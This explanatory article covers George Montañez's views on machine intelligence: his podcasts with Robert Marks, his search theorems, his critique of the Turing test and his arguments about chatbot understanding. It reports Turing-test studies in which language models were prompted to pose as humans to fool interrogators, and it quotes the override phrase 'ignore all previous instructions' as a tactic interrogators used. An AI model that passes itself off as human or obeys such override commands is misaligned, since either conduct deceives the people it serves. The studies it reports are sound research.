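# George Montañez on machine intelligence: his Mind Matters podcasts with Robert J. Marks and his Discovery Institute talks

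## Who is George Montañez, and where has he discussed AI with Robert J. Marks?

George D. Montañez is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote out in full. He is an associate professor at Harvey Mudd College in Claremont, California. Besides writing technical papers, he has occasionally spoken about what AI can and cannot do, mostly on the Mind Matters podcast, hosted by the engineer Robert J. Marks, and at events of the Discovery Institute, which runs the podcast. He and Marks agree on a good deal, though Marks makes much stronger claims about what machines will never do.

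According to Baylor University's *Green Award*, a notice of an alumni prize for 2025–26, Montañez took a first degree at the University of California, Riverside, a master's in computer science in 2011 at Baylor, where Marks teaches, and then a master's and a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The notice also lists work as a data scientist at Microsoft AI+Research and a visiting fellowship at Clare Hall, Cambridge, in 2025–26. His doctorate was on why machine learning works, according to *George Montanez*, a speaker's page for COSM, the Discovery Institute's annual technology conference. He still works on that question. In August 2026 Harvey Mudd College's *Harvey Mudd Professor George Montañez Wins Best Presentation Award for AI Research* announced a prize for a paper he wrote with Bill Zhu, a Harvey Mudd graduate, on measuring the difficulty of a task in bits of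 information. Neither Baylor's notice nor Harvey Mudd's mentions a fellowship at the Discovery Institute's AI centre, and there is no good evidence that he holds one.

### The Discovery Institute and its Bradley Center

The Discovery Institute is a non-profit in Seattle, best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that some features of nature show evidence of an intelligent cause. Mainstream scientists reject this claim. In July 2018 the institute opened the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which Marks directs. The centre sponsors Mind Matters News, a website with a podcast.

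The centre took a position on machine intelligence from the start. William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, wrote a speech for the opening, which Marks read out because Dembski could not attend. In *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Dembski wrote that machines are nowhere near human intelligence and have "zero prospects" of reaching it. The mission statement beneath the video of COSM's *AI's Role in Unlocking Human Potential* (2020) commits the centre to helping people "to realize that we are not machines".

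This matters to readers who want to know what Montañez himself thinks, because the site's writers often surround his remarks with their own. In Mind Matters News' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* (2019), for instance, the journalist Denyse O'Leary writes that "the machines don't think" and then quotes a weaker claim from Montañez: "It's almost as if we had a central nervous system without a brain."

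### What Marks holds

Marks is a professor of electrical and computer engineering and a former editor-in-chief of a leading journal on neural networks. He calls AI incredible and disruptive, but he wrote in a January 2026 letter offering lectures to an engineering society that it "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding" (Marks, 2026). He compares this limit to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge, which is mathematically proven and can't be overcome by better engineering.

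Marks's argument echoes the physicist Roger Penrose. Computers can only carry out algorithms, and some problems provably cannot be solved by any algorithm. The standard example, from Alan Turing, is deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. Marks holds that human understanding and creativity are also non-algorithmic, so no computer will ever have them. But nobody has shown that people can solve provably non-computable problems, and unless they can, the existence of such problems is no evidence that human minds differ from computers.

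Mind Matters News titled its notice of one interview with him *AI Isn't Going to Destroy the World (or Save It, Either)*. The headline writer chose the wording, but it fits Montañez's position.

Marks also relies on the Lovelace test, a test of machine creativity that Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed in 2001. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could originate nothing. A program passes if it does something its makers did not intend and cannot explain, even with full knowledge of its design, and the result is not a hardware fault. Whether a program passes depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. If engineers must trace why a large neural network gave one particular answer, which they usually cannot do, such networks pass all the time. If a general account of how the network learned is enough, almost nothing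 could pass.

The other is the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Someone who cannot read Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook in English. The person receives slips of paper with Chinese writing, looks up the characters by shape, copies out the reply that the rulebook prescribes, and sends it back. Readers outside find the replies fluent, but the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He was arguing against strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and not merely imitate one. Critics usually reply that the person is only one component, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, which would leave no part of the system outside the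 person's head. Either way, the argument assumes that the room's replies are perfect, so it concerns what a machine's success would prove and sets no limit on what a machine can do.

### The appearances

The table gives the talks, panels and podcast episodes in order.

| Date | Appearance | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "What Is Learning Anyway?", Bradley Center gala | Talk by Montañez |
| 26 October 2018 | Business ethics forum, Baylor University | Talk by Montañez on AI ethics; Mind Matters News published the text in January 2019 |
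| 3 October 2019 | Mind Matters podcast, episode 50 | Interview with Marks, first half: the Turing test |
| 10 October 2019 | Mind Matters podcast, episode 51 | Interview with Marks, second half: the Turing test and intelligent design |
| 23–25 October 2019 | COSM conference | Panel with Marks and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI |
| 25 June 2020 | Mind Matters podcast, episode 88 | Episodes 50 and 51 joined together |
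| November 2022 | COSM conference | Panel with Marks and the former Google engineer Blake Lemoine |
| 1 November 2023 | COSM conference | Panel with Marks and Dembski |
| 30 May 2024 | Mind Matters podcast, episode 293 | Recording of the 2023 panel |

Mind Matters News' *George Montañez* page lists four podcast episodes, but they contain only one interview with Marks. *Can Machines Think?* is the first half, and *The Turing Test, Artificial Intelligence, and Intelligent Design* is the second. The time stamps for *Bingecast* show the same topics in the same order, with the second half starting about twelve minutes in. The fourth entry, *The Limits and Possibilities of Artificial Intelligence*, is the conference panel. Montañez's one-to-one conversation with Marks on the podcast therefore totals roughly twenty minutes and dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

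Reissues also make the video record look larger than it is. The institute posted the 2019 panel in August 2020, and Mind Matters News' *AI's Role in Unlocking Human Potential* (2023) presented it again in July 2023 as coming from "a past COSM conference", without giving the year. Besides the panel, the 2022 conference produced a separate interview of Montañez by the philosopher Jay Richards, which the site featured in Mind Matters News' *AI's Lack of Understanding* (2023).

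There is no known joint appearance after the 2023 panel. Marks lists himself, Dembski and the writer George Gilder as the speakers on another COSM AI panel in October 2024. His list is incomplete because it omits the 2022 panel, so a later meeting is possible. Montañez's most recent contribution to the site is a February 2026 article. "Of Logic and Lawyers" argues against the near-term automation of legal work.

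### What the early talks say about learning

*George Montañez*, the Mind Matters News page that collects his writing, quotes a single question from the gala talk: can we make "approximations that are so close to ourselves" that it no longer matters that they are approximations? The site doesn't record an answer.

Montañez addressed the same question in the Baylor talk, which Mind Matters News published as *AI: Think About Ethics Before Trouble Arises* (2019). He said that current systems are not conscious in any way, and that adding more neurons to a network probably will not make them so. He called worries about superhuman AI "not entirely irrational" but "a bit premature". He said it "remains to be seen" whether approximations to minds could one day be good enough to behave like free and conscious beings. Marks has a proof of impossibility in mind, but Montañez left the question open in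 2018. He also framed it in terms of how machines would behave, and behaving like a conscious being is a weaker condition than having a mind.

The Baylor talk also contains his plainest account of learning. He said that a system that makes no assumptions beyond its training data can memorise but never generalise. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with the correct label yes or no, and the learner has seen five of them. Three labels are still unknown, so eight different rules fit everything the learner has seen. For each unseen input, four of those rules give the label yes and four give no, so the learner might as well toss a coin. To do better, it needs a bias, meaning a prior preference for some rules over others (for simple rules, say, or for rules that treat similar inputs alike). Montañez used this to make an ethical argument that, since learning systems must have biases anyway,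 their makers lose nothing by choosing biases that are just.

### The Famine of Forte

Two years earlier, Montañez had proved a more general result in *The Famine of Forte* (2016), which treats machine learning as a kind of search. In the title, "forte" means an algorithm's strength, and the "famine" is the scarcity of problems that suit it. The paper won a best student paper award at an engineering conference, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Montañez Receives IEEE SMC Best Paper Honors* (2017).

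A search problem in this framework has three parts: a finite set of candidates, a target set of the candidates that count as success, and an information resource that the search algorithm can consult. In ordinary machine learning, the candidates are possible rules, the targets are the accurate ones, and the resource is the training data. At each step, the algorithm uses its results so far to assign a probability to every candidate, then draws one. Let q be its average chance per draw of hitting a target, and let p be the chance that a blind guess hits one, which is the number of targets divided by the number of candidates.

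Each possible pairing of a target set with an information resource is a search problem. The theorem is that, for a fixed number of targets, any given algorithm reaches a success rate of q or better on at most a fraction p/q of these problems.

With a million candidates and one target, p = 0.000001. For a modest success rate of q = 0.1, p/q = 0.00001, so the algorithm can do that well on at most 1 problem in 100,000.

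The reason is that probabilities add up to 1. For a fixed input, the algorithm's draws follow some average distribution over the million candidates. At most ten candidates can have a probability of 0.1 or more, since eleven would bring the total above 1. The algorithm does well only if the target is one of those ten, or 1 in 100,000 of the candidates.

The count includes a great many hopeless problems because it pairs every resource with every target. In most of them the data are unrelated to the answer, and in some the data are misleading. Montañez compares the misleading cases to a security team with false intelligence. Real tasks are usually easier, and a second theorem in the paper covers them. It caps the success rate according to how many bits of information the resource contains about the target. With a million equally likely places for one target, the cap is one more than the number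 of bits, divided by about 19.9. Ten bits allow a success rate of at most 0.55, and at nineteen bits there is no longer a cap. Montañez calls this picture "more optimistic".

He also presents the first theorem as an answer to critics of older results of this type, who had objected that real-world problems are not all equally likely. He replies that favourable problems are a small share of the possible ones, whatever their probabilities. He is right about the number of favourable problems, but that doesn't determine how often they occur. If nearly all the tasks people care about lie within that small share, one algorithm could do well on nearly all of them. Montañez grants that an algorithm can come out ahead on average only if the real distribution of problems leans towards those that suit it.

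The theorem limits any search that lacks suitable prior information, but it does not show that machines cannot think. In his speech at the opening of the Bradley Center, Dembski drew on related theorems to argue that no algorithm can be a universal problem solver, and then credited humans with that general ability. The mathematics does not support the claim about humans. The bound holds for any process that picks candidates based on what it has seen so far, so a person looking for one target among a million, with no clue where it is, does no better than a machine.

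## Does passing the Turing test show that a machine is intelligent?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is the person. If judges cannot do so reliably, the machine passes what people now call the Turing test. Turing thought the original question "too meaningless" to discuss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. The game, by contrast, has an outcome that anyone can check. He argued, roughly, that if nobody can tell the two apart by talking to them, nobody has grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

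Montañez told Marks in the 2019 interview that the Turing test was based on a party game. Guests questioned a man and a woman in separate rooms, who both claimed to be the woman, and the host carried written notes between them so that their voices wouldn't give the answer away. Turing likewise used typed messages so that the verdict would depend only on the replies.

### Eugene Goostman and Goodhart's law

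Marks asked whether people who build programs for the Turing test are merely trying to fool the judges. Montañez mostly agreed. His example was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some people credited with passing the test in 2014. Its programmers gave it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would blame its ignorance on the boy's age and its odd grammar on English being his second language. When a judge asked "Why do birds suddenly appear?", the program replied "Just because 2 plus 2 is 5!" and asked about the judge's job. According to the Mind Matters News transcript, Montañez said that the programmers had built in random replies for questions the program couldn't handle, and that real 13-year-olds sometimes answer like that too.

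He did give Goostman some credit, pointing out that it had to fool more than 30% of its judges, so "it did something right". But the 30% threshold is weaker than it sounds, because judges who are right nearly 70% of the time can usually tell the person from the machine. The threshold comes from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitation games, notes that this prediction was not part of the criterion for passing.

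Montañez's broader complaint was that a measure stops working well once people start to optimise for it, which Marks identified as Goodhart's law. Programmers who set out to pass the Turing test work on personas and evasions, which raise the score without making the program any more intelligent.

He then said it would be "nice" if people worked towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and their systems just happened to pass the Turing test. In that case, the test would be a good metric. So he spoke of AGI as a goal worth pursuing and did not call it impossible.

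The site's editors came close to doing so in Mind Matters' *How You Can Really Know You're Talking to a Computer*, where they added a note after his remarks about "good reasons for thinking that such a machine is not possible". Mind Matters' *Is the Turing Test Misguided?* opens by describing the test as "a bit of a scam", which is also the site's phrase, not his.

A third article has the headline "Computer Science Prof: The Turing Test Was Not About Intelligence". The professor is Deepak P. of Queen's University Belfast, not Montañez, whom Mind Matters' *Computer Science Prof* (2024) quotes only on the party game. Deepak P. wrote in the magazine *Aeon* that Turing had swapped a hard question for an easier one and that AI researchers then forgot about the swap. That is a fair reading of Turing's opening paragraph. The article also quotes another contributor, Eric Holloway, who holds that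 no computer built on logic gates will ever be on the path to human intelligence. Deepak P.'s point doesn't support this claim, because a flaw in a test for intelligence is no evidence that machines can't be intelligent.

### Language models take the test

Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They have since done much better than Goostman, even though their test was harder. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; first results released in 2025) had each interrogator chat with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes and then decide which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would win half of its games.

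Every language model was told to convince the interrogator that it was human and was given some background on the game and recent news. In some games it was also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the person.

| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 73% | 36% |
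| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | not applicable | 23% |

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, against 17% for ELIZA.

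Later experiments are smaller. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in a Finnish-language test that 36 people completed in May 2026. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, and everyone judged whether the others were human. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people, though human contributions remained partly recognisable.

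Montañez was partly right about personas. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, and a shy teenager who types in slang resembles Eugene Goostman. But an excuse for bad answers is not enough in the three-party test, because the interrogator has to pick the machine over an actual person. The persona now also serves to limit how much knowledge the machine displays. Verdicts tended to be accurate when interrogators cited a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign of being human, so a language model has to withhold much of the information it could give. Marks suggested in the interview that a judge could unmask a computer by asking for the square root of 30. This works on a program that calculates the answer, but one playing a teenager can say it has no idea.

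Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. That's reasonable, but someone still had to know what to ask for. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less good at working out what that takes.

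Goodhart's law fits these results less well. OpenAI and Meta built their systems for general use, not to pass the Turing test. Montañez said the test would be a good metric in a situation close to this one, so by his own standard the passes should count as some evidence of intelligence. But Jones and Bergen picked the persona because it won, and without it both models lost more often than they won, although among the online participants the shortfall could have been due to chance.

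The failures are at least as big a problem for the test. Although GPT-4o can do vastly more than ELIZA, a simple set of rules some sixty years old, it did no better. GPT-4o's prompt told it to seem human but wasn't otherwise optimised for the game. Even so, the score didn't track ability, which is a deeper problem than the one Montañez raised. Interrogators mostly weren't looking for ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

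### The argument of "Detecting Intelligence"

Marks had invited Montañez to discuss an older and more ambitious argument. In his 2016 conference paper *Detecting Intelligence*, Montañez maintained that the Turing test and intelligent design rest on the same assumptions. He wrote it in the spirit of a *reductio ad absurdum*, which challenges a view by drawing an unwelcome consequence from it. He argued that scientists who accept the test must either give it up or reconsider intelligent design, which they regard as pseudoscience.

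The paper starts from a chain, S → W → Ŝ. S is the true sender, W is the words on the screen, and Ŝ is the judge's verdict. Because the judge sees nothing except the words, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(S;Ŝ) ≤ I(S;W)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The judge's verdict cannot contain more information about the sender than the words do.

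Suppose the sender is equally likely to be a person or a machine, so the judge starts with one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that half of all machine transcripts contain a phrase that no person ever uses, and that the transcripts are otherwise alike. The words then carry about 0.31 bits of information about the sender, which is the most any judge can get from them. A judge who knows the phrase gets all 0.31 bits and is right 75% of the time, while a judge who misses it gets none.

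Montañez concludes from this that the Turing test can work only if we can tell from an object alone whether an intelligent agent made it. He then gives three arguments, summarized below.

The first concerns what is possible:

- P1. The Turing test relies solely on information in observable artifacts.
- P2. If artifacts can reliably indicate an intelligent agent, then agents can do detectably different things from unintelligent systems, and objects can carry signs of the difference even when nobody knows their origin.
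- P3. Nature contains objects of unknown origin.
- C1. So natural objects may reliably indicate an intelligent cause.

The second concerns what counts as science:

- P4. The Turing test reliably detects intelligent agents.
- P5. It is scientifically legitimate.
- P6. The main aim of intelligent design is to develop reliable tests for intelligent agents.
- C2. Developing such tests can be legitimate science.
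- C3. So the main aim of intelligent design might be legitimate science.

The third goes furthest:

- P7. Passing the Turing test indicates a probable intelligent cause.
- P8. Passing requires that people repeatedly mistake artifacts for the products of an intelligent cause.
- P9. People have repeatedly mistaken natural objects for such products.
- C4. So the cause of natural objects has passed the Turing test.
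- C5. So that cause is probably intelligent.

In the interview, Montañez summed this up by saying the two methods "rise and fall together". He also distinguished two theories called intelligent design. The causal theory is that intelligent agents have different powers from unintelligent processes and that we can detect the difference by observation. The historical theory is that nature shows signs that an intelligence acted in the past. He told Marks that the paper concerns the causal theory. That is true of the first two arguments, but C5 is a claim about where nature came from, which belongs to the historical theory.

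Marks suggested that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is a kind of Turing test, and Montañez agreed. Astronomers try to tell from radio signals alone whether something intelligent sent them.

The paper also answers four objections, one of which is that the test might work only for language. Montañez replies that we would attribute intelligence to silent beings on another planet if we saw them building skyscrapers, and that DNA is a kind of text anyway. He is surely right that words aren't necessary.

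Another objection is that we already know organisms arose by unguided evolution. Montañez answers that we also know how computers produce their output, down to the logic gates, so if a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, no computer could qualify as intelligent. This answers the objection if it means that any known mechanism rules out intelligence. But evolution is a rival explanation to a designer, whereas logic gates are how a computer's intelligence would work if it had any. In the interview, Montañez himself discounts Goostman by explaining how its programmers produced the replies.

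The third objection is that we recognise intelligence by its likeness to our own, and an unknown designer might be nothing like us. Montañez replies that the test would then miss the designer, which is a safer error than detecting one who isn't there. He adds that the springs, gears and compasses biologists have found in living things at least suggest a mind similar to ours.

One remaining objection is that nobody can question nature the way a judge can question a machine. Montañez replies that experiments are questions of a sort, that people can tell a mayday call has an intelligent sender without asking any questions, and that Goostman's answers had so little to do with the judges' questions that the judges were in effect reading a fixed set of sentences. But he concedes that if questioning is essential, the equivalence shrinks to "a mere uncanny similarity". Goostman is a poor example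 for his argument, because Montañez agreed in the interview that its irrelevant answers were no sign of intelligence. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", though that may only mean that skilled interrogators favour such tricks.

### Human, intelligent and designed

The paper's main problem is that S changes meaning. When Montañez introduces the chain, S stands for whether the sender is a computer or a human, which the judge is trying to estimate. In the next paragraph, S stands for whether the sender is intelligent. Words can carry plenty of information about one of these variables and none about the other.

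An experiment from October 2026 shows how different evidence that a writer is human can be from evidence that the writer is intelligent. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so nobody could identify the machine by a failure to understand the story. A simple statistical model still identified the source 92.5% of the time from features of the writing. GPT-5 used denser punctuation, and people made more typos, which are a clue that a writer is human but not evidence of intelligence.

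The same study shows that judges can score well below the maximum the inequality allows. On a scale where 0 means guessing, human judges scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same task. A pass may therefore mean only that the judges missed a difference between the machine and the person. In Jones and Bergen's GPT-4.5 persona games, judges took the machine for the person 73% of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the person 73% of the time.

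Whether an object was designed is a separate question from whether it is intelligent. Detecting design in an object shows that an intelligence was behind it. We already know this about computers, including Goostman, because engineers built them. The Turing test is supposed to separate intelligent computers from unintelligent ones, and both kinds have designers. So Montañez's claim that solving one problem solves the other doesn't hold.

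The third argument also has a gap in its logic. According to P8, passing requires that people repeatedly attribute artifacts to a mind, but it doesn't follow that whatever people repeatedly attribute to a mind has passed. The argument leaves out the comparison and questioning that make the game a test. ELIZA fooled interrogators in 23% of its games and still failed, because each game included a real person for comparison. Someone who marvels at an eye doesn't have a designed eye and an undesigned one to compare, and can't question either.

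Prior odds matter too. Montañez notes that the Turing test removes differences in how likely the sender is to be human, and the odds are indeed even with one person and one machine. Nature has no comparable setup to fix the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligent senders produce human-like text 70% of the time and unintelligent ones 50% of the time. If the two kinds of sender are equally likely, human-like text raises the probability of intelligence from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. If only 1% of senders are intelligent, the same text raises it to just 1.4%. P7 could therefore be true of the Turing test without being true of nature.

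The two methods also don't have to succeed or fail together. Given Jones and Bergen's results, a scientist can reject P4 and P7 without denying that some objects reveal their makers. The scientist can still accept C1, which says only that natural objects *may* carry signs of intelligence. C3 is nearly as modest, since a legitimate aim doesn't guarantee that the tests people devise for it are good.

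### What would a designer do?

The 70% and 50% in that example are what statisticians call likelihoods, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Any inference to a designer needs both. In *How Not to Detect Design* (1999), the philosophers Fitelson, Stephens and Sober criticised Dembski's method of detecting design for leaving out one of these likelihoods. His method rules out regularity, then chance, and accepts design as what remains, without requiring anyone to work out what a designer would have been likely to produce.

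Their disagreement is clearest in the case of Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who was supposed to draw lots for the top place on the ballot. Democrats came first in 40 of 41 elections. Everyone in the debate thinks he cheated. Fitelson and colleagues conclude this because a cheat would be expected to produce such a result and a fair draw would not. Dembski needs only two facts, that a fair draw would not be expected to produce the result and that the result fits a recognisable pattern.

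Dembski replied in Metanexus' *Another Way to Detect Design?* that people often reject a hypothesis without having a rival to it. For example, they can reject the theory that the moon is made of cheese without having a better one. He also argued that his critics were borrowing from his approach without saying so. The relevant probability, about 1 in 50 billion, is that of getting at least 40 Democrats, and he said comparing likelihoods gives no reason to group the outcomes this way.

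The second point is wrong because the comparison also works on the exact sequence. A clerk who favours his own party nine times out of ten is about three billion times more likely to produce Caputo's particular sequence than a fair coin is. The point about cheese is correct, but it doesn't justify Dembski's conclusion of design, because rejecting one explanation leaves every other one open, including those nobody has thought of yet.

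Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, found problems with two standard criticisms of intelligent design, that it is unfalsifiable and that nature's many imperfect adaptations refute it. The demand he and his colleagues make is narrower, and SETI can meet it. Dembski's example is the film *Contact*, in which astronomers receive a long sequence of prime numbers. They know roughly what stars and gas clouds emit, and can guess that a sender who wanted attention might choose primes.

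Montañez does not cite this debate, but he comes closest to saying what a designer of nature would do in his remark about springs and gears. A mind like ours might well put gears in an animal. One of his examples is an insect whose interlocking gears keep its legs in step when it jumps. But an insect that jumps straight escapes more predators, so natural selection would favour the gears too, and finding them does little to show whether they came from a designer or from natural selection.

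## Do fluent chatbots understand what they say?

Montañez thinks fluent chatbots don't understand what they say, and his main evidence is their mistakes. He argued this at COSM on 10 November 2022, on a panel with Marks and Blake Lemoine. Lemoine was a software engineer who had publicly suggested that Google's chatbot LaMDA might be sentient (able to feel or have experiences). Google had dismissed him that July. According to Reuters' *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022), the company said he had violated its policies and called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded".

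### The panel with Blake Lemoine

Mind Matters News had announced the venture capitalist Matt McIlwain as moderator. The details of the discussion come from Mind Matters' *Experts at COSM Debate Whether Chatbot was Sentient* (2022), in which Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute mixes quotations with his own arguments.

Marks, who spoke first, showed eight faces, four of them computer-generated, and said that only the real ones had a person behind them, however similar they looked. Montañez then recommended asking chatbots "adversarial questions", chosen to expose a system's weaknesses. He said that the resulting failures usually reveal "no understanding whatsoever". Luskin describes such a question as one a bot "wasn't properly programmed to answer", but that description fits a scripted program like Eugene Goostman better than LaMDA, which learned from data.

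Montañez also warned against descriptions that excuse a system's errors, such as the presentation of one chatbot, evidently Goostman, as an "immigrant teenager". Luskin applies the warning to Lemoine, who had compared LaMDA to a child, but Lemoine's remark was closer to a compliment. *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) quotes him as saying that if he hadn't known LaMDA was a program, he would have taken it for a young "kid that happens to know physics". Montañez's point is still a good one, because if every bad answer is put down to childishness, no answer can count against the system. But children do make plenty of silly mistakes about things they partly understand.

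Lemoine told the audience he wasn't trying to convince anyone. He said a chatbot's training data is "analogous to the experiences that a human has had", and its neural network is analogous to a brain. This is a fair answer to Luskin's suggestion that LaMDA was repeating phrases its programmers had given it. It doesn't show that LaMDA experienced anything, since reading about an experience is different from having it. In a later Mind Matters podcast, *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?*, Marks made this point with the example of someone born without taste or smell, who can learn all about lemons and still not know what sourness is like. Lemoine replied that you could give the computer a tongue, which may be possible, but LaMDA didn't have one.

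Montañez also discussed the panel in a separate interview with Jay Richards. COSM says only that the interview covers where he agreed and disagreed with the other panelists. Mind Matters News adds that he finds AI impressive but thinks the systems lack understanding and sentience. Its summary doesn't give his reasons, and the panel remarks Luskin quotes from him are about understanding, not sentience.

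### The lightning exchange

Luskin's main example comes from the transcript Lemoine published in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). A colleague of Lemoine's told LaMDA that it resembled Johnny 5, a film robot that becomes conscious after lightning strikes it. LaMDA replied that it was "a bit afraid of lightning" and not sure "that would work for me".

Luskin objects that fear of lightning wouldn't stop lightning from working. He adds that if LaMDA needed a lightning strike to become sentient, it couldn't already be afraid. He introduces the exchange by saying Montañez offered examples of LaMDA's lack of understanding, but he doesn't quote Montañez on this exchange, so the analysis may be entirely Luskin's.

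The analysis isn't strong, because nobody had told LaMDA that it needed lightning, and a nervous person might make the same remark as a joke. The better objection is that LaMDA had already claimed to be sentient, so it wouldn't have needed lightning. Even then, "work for me" is too vague to prove much.

The same transcript contains a clearer failure. LaMDA said that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and began to feel lonely. A few lines later, it said that people feel lonely after days of separation but that "I don't have that separation". Lemoine edited some of the questions for readability but none of LaMDA's replies. He also joined several chat sessions together, so a break between sessions could explain the contradiction. If both remarks came from one session, they are the kind of contradiction Montañez's method is supposed to find.

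Some of the questions were also leading rather than adversarial. Near the start, Lemoine said he assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A Google spokeswoman quoted by the Oxford Uehiro Centre said LaMDA tends to go along with leading questions.

Lemoine did ask LaMDA harder questions at other times. He told Marks that he once asked which religion it would belong to if it were a religious official in Israel, expecting any answer to reveal a bias. It chose "the one true religion, the Jedi order". Lemoine took this as a joke to avoid a tense question, but a sceptic could call it nonsense, so whether an odd answer counts as a failure depends partly on what the listener already believes. In the same podcast, Lemoine dismissed an older language model, GPT-3, because it contradicted itself and got basic logic confused. He and Montañez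 disagreed about LaMDA, but both treated failures of this kind as evidence.

### "Of Logic and Lawyers"

Montañez returned to the argument in February 2026, after a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes Suleyman as expecting human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". Suleyman said AI would, within 12 to 18 months, fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants and others do at a computer.

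The economist Gary Smith, a fellow of the Bradley Center, called this "unrealistic blather" in Mind Matters' *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients* (2026). He argued that language models invent court cases and can't weigh the details of a real one, for example to advise a client on a plea bargain. A reader then asked GPT-5.2 to analyse Smith's article. According to its output, Smith was almost certainly right about the next 18 months but went too far in saying that language models cannot produce subjective probabilities. Smith called the analysis impressive.

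In Mind Matters' *Of Logic and Lawyers*, Montañez finds Smith's overall case compelling and agrees that full automation isn't close. He is less impressed by GPT-5.2's analysis. He points out that the internet is full of people accusing each other of overreach, and that the model's training data almost certainly included Smith's books and articles. He also stops short of Smith's strongest claim, that no amount of training could prepare a language model for a lawyer's harder work, saying he is "reluctant to place hard restrictions on what AI systems will eventually do".

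Montañez gives two examples of chatbot errors. GPT-5 told him that the word "inconvenience" contains three i's, when it has two. In the other example, a user asked ChatGPT whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it recommended walking. When the user asked how to wash the car after walking there, it replied that the staff would handle it and the user would walk back "with a sparkling car". It recommended driving only after the user pointed out that the car would still be at home.

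According to Montañez, people who ask whether to walk or drive usually care about distance, so the model followed that pattern. He argues that the same mechanism produces its correct answers, so a failure shows how the model arrives at everything it writes. He compares these systems to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. He also cites a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which, by his account, irrelevant details in mathematical word problems cut the accuracy of leading models by up to 65%. He accepts that engineers may since have fixed much of this, but compares the fixes to plasters that leave the cause of the wound untreated.

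It is odd that Montañez relies on two anecdotes of failure just after dismissing GPT-5.2's success as an anecdote. He admits that anecdotes "cut both ways". A single failure refutes the claim that a model always understands, but it doesn't show that the model never does.

### Do mistakes show a lack of understanding?

The spelling mistake is poor evidence that the model doesn't understand the word. Language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters, which can make letters hard to count even for a model that knows what an inconvenience is.

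The car wash is a better example, and the mistake Montañez found is common. Wunderlich put a 50-metre version of the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post for the AI company Opper. On a single try, 42 chose walking. Over ten tries, only five chose driving every time.

But the post also reports that when 10,000 people answered the same question, only 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others may have clicked carelessly, but nearly all of them presumably know that a car has to be at the car wash. So it's possible to understand the facts and still make this mistake.

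Montañez anticipates this reply. He says that people aren't reasoning validly when they rely on a shortcut, but that they can also draw conclusions from premises, while shortcuts are "all an LLM has". He adds that anyone who argues that people can't reason refutes their own argument. His critics don't need to claim that, though. If people sometimes reason validly and sometimes make mistakes, then a model's mistakes alone don't prove that it never reasons, so Montañez's argument has to rest on his claim that LLMs have only shortcuts.

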